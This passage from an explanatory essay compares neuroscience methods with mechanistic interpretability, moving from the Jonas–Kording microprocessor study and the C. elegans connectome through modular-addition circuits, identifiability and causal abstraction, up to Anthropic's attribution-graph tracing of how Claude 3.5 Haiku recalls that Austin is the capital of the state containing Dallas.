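The other analyses also found real patterns. One algorithm sorts neurons into types by their connections, and Jonas and Kording reported its results for the part of the chip around three registers, small stores of one byte each. It identified transistors that hold a value between clock ticks, others that mostly turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse, and others that connect the registers to shared data wires. These groups have different uses, but the transistors are all physically the same type, and the grouping does not show how the processor works.

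Jonas and Kording measured tuning by treating each transistor's switch from off to on as the firing of a neuron, and comparing the firing rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to particular brightnesses. None of the five they illustrate has a direct role in setting the brightness, and the tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

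Correlations were misleading in another way. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that the transistors work independently. But a model that assumed independence was very bad at predicting how often many of them would switch together. Recordings from real neurons show the same combination, and neuroscientists often take it as a clue to how the neurons interact. The chip produces much the same statistics even though its transistors interact in simple ways.

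Jonas and Kording also averaged the activity in several regions and used a method called Granger causality to test whether one region's past activity helped predict another's future activity. The method correctly detected the registers' influence on the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Finally, they reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six underlying signals. Some matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. They could recognise these matches because they already had a list of 25 known signals.

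### What engineers know, and Marr's levels

An engineer would say that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which turns on the parts needed to carry it out. If the instruction is to add the contents of two registers, the arithmetic unit does the addition, and a later instruction may save the result to memory.

Engineers can also say how the addition works. Binary numbers have only the digits 0 and 1, and a one-bit adder deals with a single column. From the digits a and b and the carry c from the previous column, it produces a sum digit s and a new carry c′:

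$$s = (a + b + c) \bmod 2, \qquad c' = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a + b + c \geq 2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A one-bit adder given 1 and 1 outputs 0 and carries 1. A row of eight of these adders can add two bytes. Each adder consists of logic gates, such as the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Each gate consists of a few transistors.

This description covers different levels of analysis, a scheme the neuroscientist David Marr developed with Tomaso Poggio in the 1970s. The scheme usually has three levels. The computational level is the problem a system solves and why, which here is adding two numbers because a program needs the total. The algorithmic level is the steps, here working from right to left and carrying. The implementation level consists of the physical parts that carry out the steps. A description at one level doesn't fully determine the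 others. Electromechanical relays could follow the same steps as the transistors, and some faster adders reach the same totals by working out the carries in advance.

Jonas and Kording had complete data about the implementation, but none of their analyses identified the adder from it. The wiring map determines that the circuit adds, much as the particles in Putnam's peg determine its shape, but someone still has to recognize that it adds. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) includes this step in its definition of success by requiring a faithful summary in a few bits, so storing a simulation of the whole system does not count.

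Yuri Lazebnik, whose 2002 essay on whether a biologist could fix a radio inspired the study, had a more practical test of whether people understand a device, which was whether they can repair it. The lesion results would not help much with a repair. If a chip can't start any of the games, any of 1,560 transistors could be at fault. Someone who knows about the adder can give the chip some sums and see which column comes out wrong.

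### Weak methods, or the wrong machine?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some of the audience told him he was attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. The paper says that it tests the "naïve use" of classic tools and that newer ones might do better.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, showed that part of the problem is breaking only one thing at a time. They evolved a small neural network to play Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 made almost no difference, but cutting the connection that feeds that neuron's output back to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Apparently, a faulty neuron 0 disrupted the network more than a missing one.

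They then removed units in many combinations and calculated each unit's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for sharing out the proceeds of teamwork:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|\Pi|} \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} \left[ v(S_{\pi,i} \cup \{i\}) - v(S_{\pi,i}) \right]$$

Here v is the score that a set of units achieves, Π is the set of all possible orders for adding the units, and S is the set of units added before unit i. Suppose either of two units alone is enough to score 1 point. Removing one at a time leaves the score at 1, so neither appears to matter. In the Shapley calculation, whichever unit comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets an average of 1/2. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important in the network.

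This is a better way to find important units, but ranking them does not explain what they do. Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine the network's workings separately. They traced the largest contributions to connections through which two neurons inhibit themselves and each other.

Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, told Science News that comparing the chip to a brain was "provocative, but misleading", because brains evolved, have spare circuits that take over when others fail, and rewire themselves as they learn. A chip runs whatever program it is given, but in a brain, he said, "the software is the hardware". Jonas and Kording agree that people should be careful about generalising from chips, but they reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is deterministic and has far fewer modules and only one type of transistor.

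I think Sejnowski's point about software especially weakens the lesion example. The 6502 is a general-purpose machine, so we know in advance that none of its transistors is specific to a game. In a brain or a trained neural network, learning shapes the parts, and some could be specialised for one task. A neural network also resembles a brain in having backups, but researchers can record and change everything in it, as they can with the simulated chip.

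A third reply is that better-chosen interventions might have recovered the design. NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests varying the voltages on one transistor until its behaviour is clear, then doing the same with small groups to identify the logic gates, and then with adders and larger modules. With the wiring map, this might produce a description that would satisfy an engineer. But this requires knowing which transistors to group together, and nobody knows what the modules of a brain are, or whether it has a hierarchy of them.

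Wang and Kording (2022) later took a step in this direction in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*. They perturbed single transistors in the same chip and looked for changes elsewhere within half a clock cycle, before the effects could spread far. In one period they found only about 300 causal links among 36,000 pairs. The results show which transistors directly affect which others at a given moment, and in which direction. The wiring map alone did not show this. Someone would still have to recognise an adder among the links. Jonas and Kording had suggested that better theories would help, since researchers who knew the chip has adders could have searched for them.

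### The worm's wiring diagram

Since 1986, biologists have had a map like the chip's for one animal, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with some 300 neurons. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the first diagram took 15 years, and the researchers traced neurons through printed electron micrographs with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between nerve and muscle, and 600 gap junctions, which link cells electrically. The diagram combines parts of five animals, including a larva and a male.

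The wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* has let researchers make predictions that would be impractical to get by experiment. *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* removed every possible pair and triplet of 279 neurons on a computer, more than 3.6 million combinations, and calculated how many of the worm's 95 body-wall muscles its touch neurons could still control independently. Some predictions of this kind have held up. In 2017 Yan, Vértes and colleagues used the wiring to predict that PDB, a neuron with no known function, was needed for normal movement. When they destroyed it in live worms, the worms' large bends changed.

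But the diagram does not reliably show whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured this directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs, or 66% of those possible in the head. They then compared the responses with the predictions of a model based on the wiring. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but overall the agreement was poor, with an R² below 0 (1 is perfect). It remained poor when they adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to fit the data.

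One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with. Agreement improved somewhat in mutant worms that lack much of this signalling. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* later presented a separate draft map of it.

The diagram therefore leaves out some causes of the worm's behaviour, whereas the chip's map, together with the known behaviour of a transistor, includes everything that affects the games. A neural network is like the chip because its files contain the strength and sign of every connection. Researchers only have to work out what the connections do together.

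Whole-worm models are still limited. OpenWorm, a collaborative project that began in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that its simulated body sends no feedback to its nervous system. BAAIWorm, from 2024, responds to its surroundings and moves in a realistic zigzag. Neither reproduces the full range of a worm's behaviour, which includes learning. As of 2025, no large dataset contained simultaneous recordings of at least 90% of a worm's neurons.

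Realistic movement is also weak evidence that a model works as the animal does. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's six legs. The fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. Only the translating network learned, and Brunton and colleagues say a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's neurons.

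### Finding the parts and describing the process

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI researchers often stop where the lesion experiment did. They find a neuron or circuit that affects a behaviour and call the finding a mechanistic explanation, without saying what operation the neuron or circuit performs or how the steps lead to the output. This can give a false sense of understanding. In work on how language models recall facts, for example, locating a component that seemed to store a fact did not reliably show researchers where to edit that fact.

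They recommend describing a behaviour at several levels and using each to check the others. They restore a level from Marr and Poggio's original scheme, which sits between the algorithm and the hardware and describes the basic operations from which a system builds its algorithms. They cite the GPT-2 small circuit as a good example of breaking a mechanism into steps. At the computational level, the task is to name the person who receives the drink. The algorithm is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. The 26 attention heads are the implementation. From a list of the heads alone, we would have known where to look, but not that the model eliminates the repeated name.

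Similarly, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits speech involves, but Vilas and colleagues say that neuroscientists understood the parts better only after proposing the computational steps. Vilas and colleagues also suggest trying interpretability methods on systems whose design is known, to see whether the methods can expose a false account. Jonas and Kording had proposed the microprocessor for this purpose.

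Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an ablation can show that a component matters but not what it does. To establish that, they say, researchers should state what operation they think the component performs and predict what disturbing it will and won't change. For example, if a transistor produces the carry in the rightmost column, a fault that keeps the carry at 0 should make 1 + 1 come out wrong but leave 1 + 0 correct. Checking those two sums is a much more specific test of the transistor's role than checking whether Donkey Kong starts.

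Researchers also have to find out how the roles depend on one another. In an example from Hu and colleagues, neurons on both sides of a mouse's brain are active while it prepares a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Each side can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which the experimenters could not have learned by silencing one side at a time.

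## Small networks explained in full

Researchers have worked out the algorithms inside a few small trained networks from their weights, though nobody designed those algorithms as engineers designed the 6502. The standard example is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which studies a one-layer transformer, a very small network of the kind behind chatbots. The network had learned to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. It has four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers.

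### Adding angles

On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 is 3. One way to work this out is to count each hour as 30°. Then 7 is 210° and 8 is 240°. They add up to 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, and 90° is 3 o'clock.

The network does much the same with 113 positions instead of 12. Its embedding, the table that turns each input into a list of numbers, places every number a on a circle by storing the cosine and sine of an angle:

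$$a \mapsto (\cos w_k a,\ \sin w_k a), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how far round the circle each step from one number to the next goes. Let θ be the angle for a, and φ the angle for b. The attention heads and neurons combine the sines and cosines of the two angles according to identities from school trigonometry, which give the cosine and sine of the total:

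$$\cos(\theta + \varphi) = \cos\theta \cos\varphi - \sin\theta \sin\varphi$$
$$\sin(\theta + \varphi) = \cos\theta \sin\varphi + \sin\theta \cos\varphi$$

For 7 and 8 on the clock, these give 0 and 1, which are the cosine and sine of 90°. Finally, the network scores each possible answer c by how closely its angle matches that of the sum:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

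Here α is the weight given to each frequency. With a single frequency on the clock, 3 scores cos 0° = 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer gets the top score at all five. With just one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 is only about 3° from the right one and scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer is 172° away and scores −0.99.

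A table of all 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums would predict every answer, but it would be the same for any network that adds correctly, so it can't show how this one adds. A list of every neuron's activation for every sum would describe this specific network, but it would contain about 6.5 million numbers, and a reader would still have to find the circles in them. The formula fits on one line, predicts the answers and specifies what the parts compute.

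The explanation is not complete. Nanda and colleagues found that a simple expression in one frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variance in each of 433 neurons, but it fits the other 79 less well. These omissions hardly affect the result. When they replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with the expressions, accuracy stayed the same and the loss, a measure of error that also counts low confidence in right answers, rose by only 3%. When they removed everything except the five frequencies from the output scores, the loss fell by 70%, so the other components had been making the predictions slightly worse. Removing the ten signals that carry the sines and cosines from the neurons to the output made the network perform worse than random guessing.

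The formula also helped explain how the network learned. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the sums. It soon memorised those but got most of the others wrong. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get almost all of them right, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. By measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies, they found that the circular method had been developing since about pass 1,400, long before the jump. They could not have chosen that measurement from a list of activations without first finding the pattern. The measurement has limited practical use because they had to know which frequencies the finished network would use, and they could not predict when a jump would come.

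### The same sums by another method

The formula describes one network, and other networks add differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer used the method above, which they call the clock. When they fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the input, the network also placed the numbers on circles but combined them in a different way, which they call the pizza.

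The pizza method uses the point halfway between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 7 and 8 lies in the direction of 225°, and the midpoint of 1 and 2 in the direction of 45°. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints lie on one line through the centre, as does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 3 on the clock. The network therefore only has to identify which line the midpoint is nearest to, as if the clock face were cut into slices. This requires only absolute values, which neurons that compute max(0, x) can easily produce, whereas the clock method needs to multiply the two inputs together, which attention can do.

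The pizza method can't distinguish the sums of pairs on opposite sides of the clock. For example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are different sums, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, which lies on every line. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs give a weak signal. The network compensates by using several circles. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

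The faint signal also allows researchers to tell the methods apart, because it adds a factor to the scores:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from each circle, and the clock formula explained about 75%. Someone who had never thought of the pizza formula might consider 75% a reasonably good fit.

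Both networks get every sum right, so testing their answers would not distinguish them. Some networks may combine the two methods. Many others use neither, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers on circles by Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, most of which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. *Progress measures* therefore explains one network well but doesn't explain how networks add in general. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a description general enough to cover the variants.

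A network can also seem unintelligible because researchers have analysed it with the wrong mathematics. When they looked for the same waves in networks that multiply modulo a prime, they found every frequency at once, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mess came from the analysis. For example, when successive powers of 3 are divided by 7, they leave remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so each number from 1 to 6 has a place in that list. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding their places, 2 and 3, and looking up the fifth number, which is 5, the same remainder that 12 leaves. A number's place is called its discrete logarithm, and it turns multiplication into addition. Once the analysis took account of this, a few clear frequencies appeared. A full trace would have contained all the numbers needed for this analysis from the start.

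### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Nanda and colleagues supported their formula with several separate checks. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a common measure. They use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy, then measure how short the proof is and how close the bound is to the real accuracy. Both measures are needed because a trivial proof can show that accuracy is at least 0%.

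They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, rather than to add. The models' average accuracy is 99.92%. Each has one attention head and no MLP neurons. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to.

Without knowing any of this, someone could still prove a model's accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. Knowing how the model divides into parts makes the proof much shorter. For example, Gross and colleagues proved that a model of this type is right on the input 5, 20, 60, 12 if it is right on the inputs made up of only 60, 12 and 5, and on those made up of only 60, 12 and 20. So it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs use the account of what the head does and replace some of the weights with simple approximations.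 Where the explanation leaves something out, these proofs have to assume the worst case.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the account of the attention head | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate two parts of the model, with careful limits on the error | 2 million | 61.0% |
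| The same approximations with cruder limits on the error | 4 million | 0.0003% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally used more understanding of the model. Among proofs that relied on the same approximation, the guarantee was better when the approximation fitted the model more closely. An explanation therefore scores well on this measure if it is both brief and accurate, whether or not anyone finds it clear.

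The bottom row of the table shows how unexplained residue can weaken a proof. An approximation leaves small errors with no apparent pattern, which mostly cancel out when the model runs, but a proof must allow for the worst case, in which they add up. If a hundred errors of 0.01 have random signs, their total is typically about 0.1, but in the worst case it is 1. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of several matrices that the model multiplies together, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, even a researcher who understood everything that can be understood about a large network might be unable to prove much about it. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of the typical case.

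The proofs also revealed nothing important about the models that Gross and colleagues did not already know. Checking every input gave a better guarantee, but this was feasible only for inputs of up to four numbers. With ten numbers there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs, so a guarantee would require some explanation of how the model works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite follow-up work from 2024 and 2025 and say the proof method can evaluate any causal-mechanistic explanation.

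### Many explanations of one tiny network

More than one explanation may pass the same test. Identifiability, a term borrowed from statistics, is whether the evidence singles out one explanation or fits several incompatible ones. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied identifiability in a network small enough to try nearly every possible explanation. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

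The researchers first listed every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that gave all the right answers on their own. For each of these, they then looked for ways to label every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that agreed with the neuron's activations. They found an average of 536 ways per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, from algorithm to network. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". For each candidate algorithm, they searched for neurons that matched the intermediate steps and kept only the matches that still held when they swapped activations between inputs. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in all.

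Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number. In a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

The totals overstate the problem. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by only one connection, and a circuit passes the test if it works alone, even if the network can do without it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how a stricter test can narrow the choice, using a model that copies its input to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Either node alone reproduces the behaviour, so preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie. But setting A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the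 output 1, which an account with only B fails to predict. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out the account with only A, so only the account with both nodes remains.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that an explanation always has to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that start from different quantities and make the same predictions. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do it. Some variety is also unavoidable, because we can describe the same circuit at several levels of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. But Méloux and colleagues had fixed the level of detail and the behaviour to explain, and many of their explanations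 still disagreed about what the network computes and where. An auditor who has to report which rule a system follows can't pick among such explanations for convenience.

Researchers have since looked for the same problem in language models, with conflicting results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs while keeping the task the same, and found different circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits were functionally interchangeable, so the differences mattered little. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven of the choices an analyst has to make, and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. The paper focuses on explanations that a company files with a regulator, where two competent analysts could submit different accounts of the same system.

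*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested groups of 12 neurons in three small language models. One question leads from *The Lion King* through its hero, Simba, to the answer, Scar. Replacing the 12 activations with those from a simpler question, whose answer is Simba, made the models prefer Simba. Across all the questions, such replacements changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce the change. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less sure of its answer, but in only 4 of the other 13. The comparison is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results.

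### Matching any algorithm to any network

The search from algorithm to network relies on a theory called causal abstraction, which specifies when a detailed system carries out a simpler algorithm. In a small example, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, consider a network that takes four numbers and says whether two comparisons agree, meaning that "the first equals the second" and "the third equals the fourth" are both true or both false. One pair of its hidden units computes:

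$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1)$$

Both units are 0 if the first two inputs are equal, and exactly one is above 0 if they differ. We can therefore read "the two units are equal" as "the first two inputs are equal". To test this reading, a researcher copies both units' values from a run on one input into a run on another, and checks whether the output matches what the algorithm would give for the second input if its comparison result came from the first. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps in which the outputs match.

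In a trained network, the result of a comparison may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first recode the activations and then look for the result in the recoded version. They usually use only linear recodings that rotate or reflect the space of activations, but the theory doesn't require this.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such limit the test is empty. If a network does a task correctly, then under a few further assumptions some recoding will match it perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The most important assumptions are that each layer retains enough information to identify the input, and that each layer has some pattern of activations that leads to any given output. An unrestricted recoding can then identify the input, carry out the algorithm itself and choose a pattern that gives the required output.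 (The others are that the inputs are countable, as texts are, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.)

Such recodings can also be learned. Sutter and colleagues studied Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task from the GPT-2 small circuit, which is to name the person who receives something. Their algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. With a flexible recoding, the algorithm perfectly matched even untrained models with random weights.

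Sutter and colleagues also found limits to this result, which seems to threaten any claim that a network follows a particular algorithm. When they tested a recoding on names that were not in its training data, the match broke down. They describe the perfect match in their proof as extreme overfitting, or fitting the particular cases instead of the general pattern. Linear recodings gave more sensible results, matching the largest model well only once it had learned the task. But they are reluctant to conclude that networks store information linearly, because even linear recodings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. They see no principled way to decide how complex a recoding should be allowed to be.

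Philosophers have raised a version of this objection in debates about minds. If any mapping from physical states to the steps of a computation is allowed, almost anything computes almost anything. Geiger and colleagues respond that the theory was always meant to restrict the mapping, and that mappings should be judged by how well they generalise and predict. This seems right, and it is why the objection does little to weaken the formula for modular addition. Nanda and colleagues read the sines and cosines from the neurons with ten linear directions, and their formula covers all 12,769 inputs, most of which the network had not seen in training. No one can check every input to a language model, so a match that holds on the tested sentences may fail on others.

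### Networks trained to be readable

Another response is to change the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published by OpenAI in November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of each model as they could while keeping its performance on that task. The remaining circuits were small enough to draw on a whiteboard, and about one-sixteenth the size of those from ordinary models with similar overall ability.

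One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string. In ablation tests, the circuits did well on faithfulness and completeness.

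A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over the preceding text and uses a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and when they tested the complete model, it did fail on longer lists. Extra opening brackets in an earlier comment could also cause errors. A developer could act on these findings, and either failure would have been hard to predict from a list of activations.

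*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models can also be understood individually, unlike those in an ordinary model. A single weight may still have different roles in several circuits.

The main drawback is that forcing more weights to zero, which makes the circuits smaller, also makes the predictions worse for a model of a given size. A larger model can recover some of the loss, but Gao and colleagues had not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights and keep the circuits readable. Developers would also have to train such models from scratch, and Gao and colleagues call them extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. The three circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand each took a researcher about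 a day, even though they had chosen circuits that looked simple.

To explain models already in use, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. They penalise the sparse model when swapping activations across a bridge changes the ordinary model's output. The results are preliminary. The explanation also depends on the bridges, so researchers would need to show that the translation holds on text outside the training data before using the sparse circuit to explain the ordinary model.

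## Tracing how a language model recalls a fact

Commercial language models are far larger than the networks whose algorithms researchers have worked out in full, and nobody trained them to be easy to understand. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), an attempt to trace one of its own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin", and the researchers wanted to know how it gets there. It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have seen enough similar sentences in training to go from Dallas to Austin in a single step. Researchers can't tell which route the model takes from its answer alone, because both lead to "Austin".

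### A stand-in for the model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. Because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, they trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of every MLP block using features that are easier to label than neurons. Each feature reads the model's shared channel at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, but only about a hundred are active at each token. Substituting the transcoder for the MLP blocks produces a replacement model.

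This replacement only roughly copies the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement for a small 18-layer model on text where the original had predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's only half the time.

They therefore build a corrected version for each prompt. In this version, the attention patterns, which determine where each token gets information, come from the original model's run on that prompt. An error node adds the difference wherever the features don't reproduce an MLP block's output. The corrected version then matches the original's activations and output exactly, but only because the corrections force it to, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way. A different prompt would need different corrections.

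With the attention patterns fixed, the influence of one feature on another becomes simple arithmetic:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here a is the activation of the source feature s, w is the strength of its connection to the target feature t on this prompt, and A is the contribution of s to t. If a "Dallas" feature had an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it would contribute 2. The contributions reaching a feature add up, and the feature becomes active if the total passes a threshold. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, from the prompt's tokens through the features and error nodes to the output.

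Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues prune the least important ones, which typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections remain, so a researcher groups features with related meanings by hand, under labels such as "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues did not find the raw graphs particularly useful until they built an interactive interface for exploring them.

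The graph is therefore far from complete, even before pruning. Nobody can interpret the error nodes. Because the method copies the attention patterns, it can show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended to one token rather than another. In one example, the 18-layer model completes the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG" after the prompt has supplied the N. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly by affecting attention.

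### From Dallas to Austin

In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activate features that make the answer "Austin" more likely.

The trace so far describes only the replacement model. To check it in Haiku itself, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original activation, a stronger intervention than ablation. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed "say a capital" instead, Haiku produced words that were not capitals.

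The researchers had labelled and grouped the features before these experiments, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. Some agreement between the graph and the results was still guaranteed, because their procedure holds the earlier layers at chosen values and the direct effects there have to match. They consider changes in Haiku's output the most important evidence.

In the strongest test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step. They traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching group of "California" features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Although the prompt still mentioned Dallas, the later steps used the state the researchers had supplied. Other substitutions also worked, though the researchers had to activate the features more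 strongly for some places that are not US states.

This meets Woodward's standard for an explanation because it shows how the answer depends on a particular step. It also supports the prediction that, in a case the researchers had not yet tried, the capital will change with the state.

The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin", so a single-step association exists alongside the two-step route. Another feature makes "Austin" less likely just when the model is about to output it. Lindsey and colleagues suspect, but are not sure, that such features regulate the model's confidence. It is therefore true that Haiku works out the state first on this prompt, but that description leaves out part of the mechanism.

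Ameisen and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied. When the 18-layer model completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", one route began at "plays" and "sport" and promoted sports in general, while the other began at the name and promoted basketball. Suppressing the start of either route strongly affected the answer but had much less effect on the other route.

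Even a good graph doesn't predict the result of every intervention. For 36 + 59, Haiku appears to work out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer separately. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but Haiku answered 91.

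Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose to publish successes, and say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. That figure of a quarter is an informal estimate by the people who built the tools. It reflects how often they felt they had learned something, not how often someone else could use the graph to predict or repair the model.

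### The same question in the model's own neurons

Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. They used the model's original neurons as their units instead of training a transcoder.

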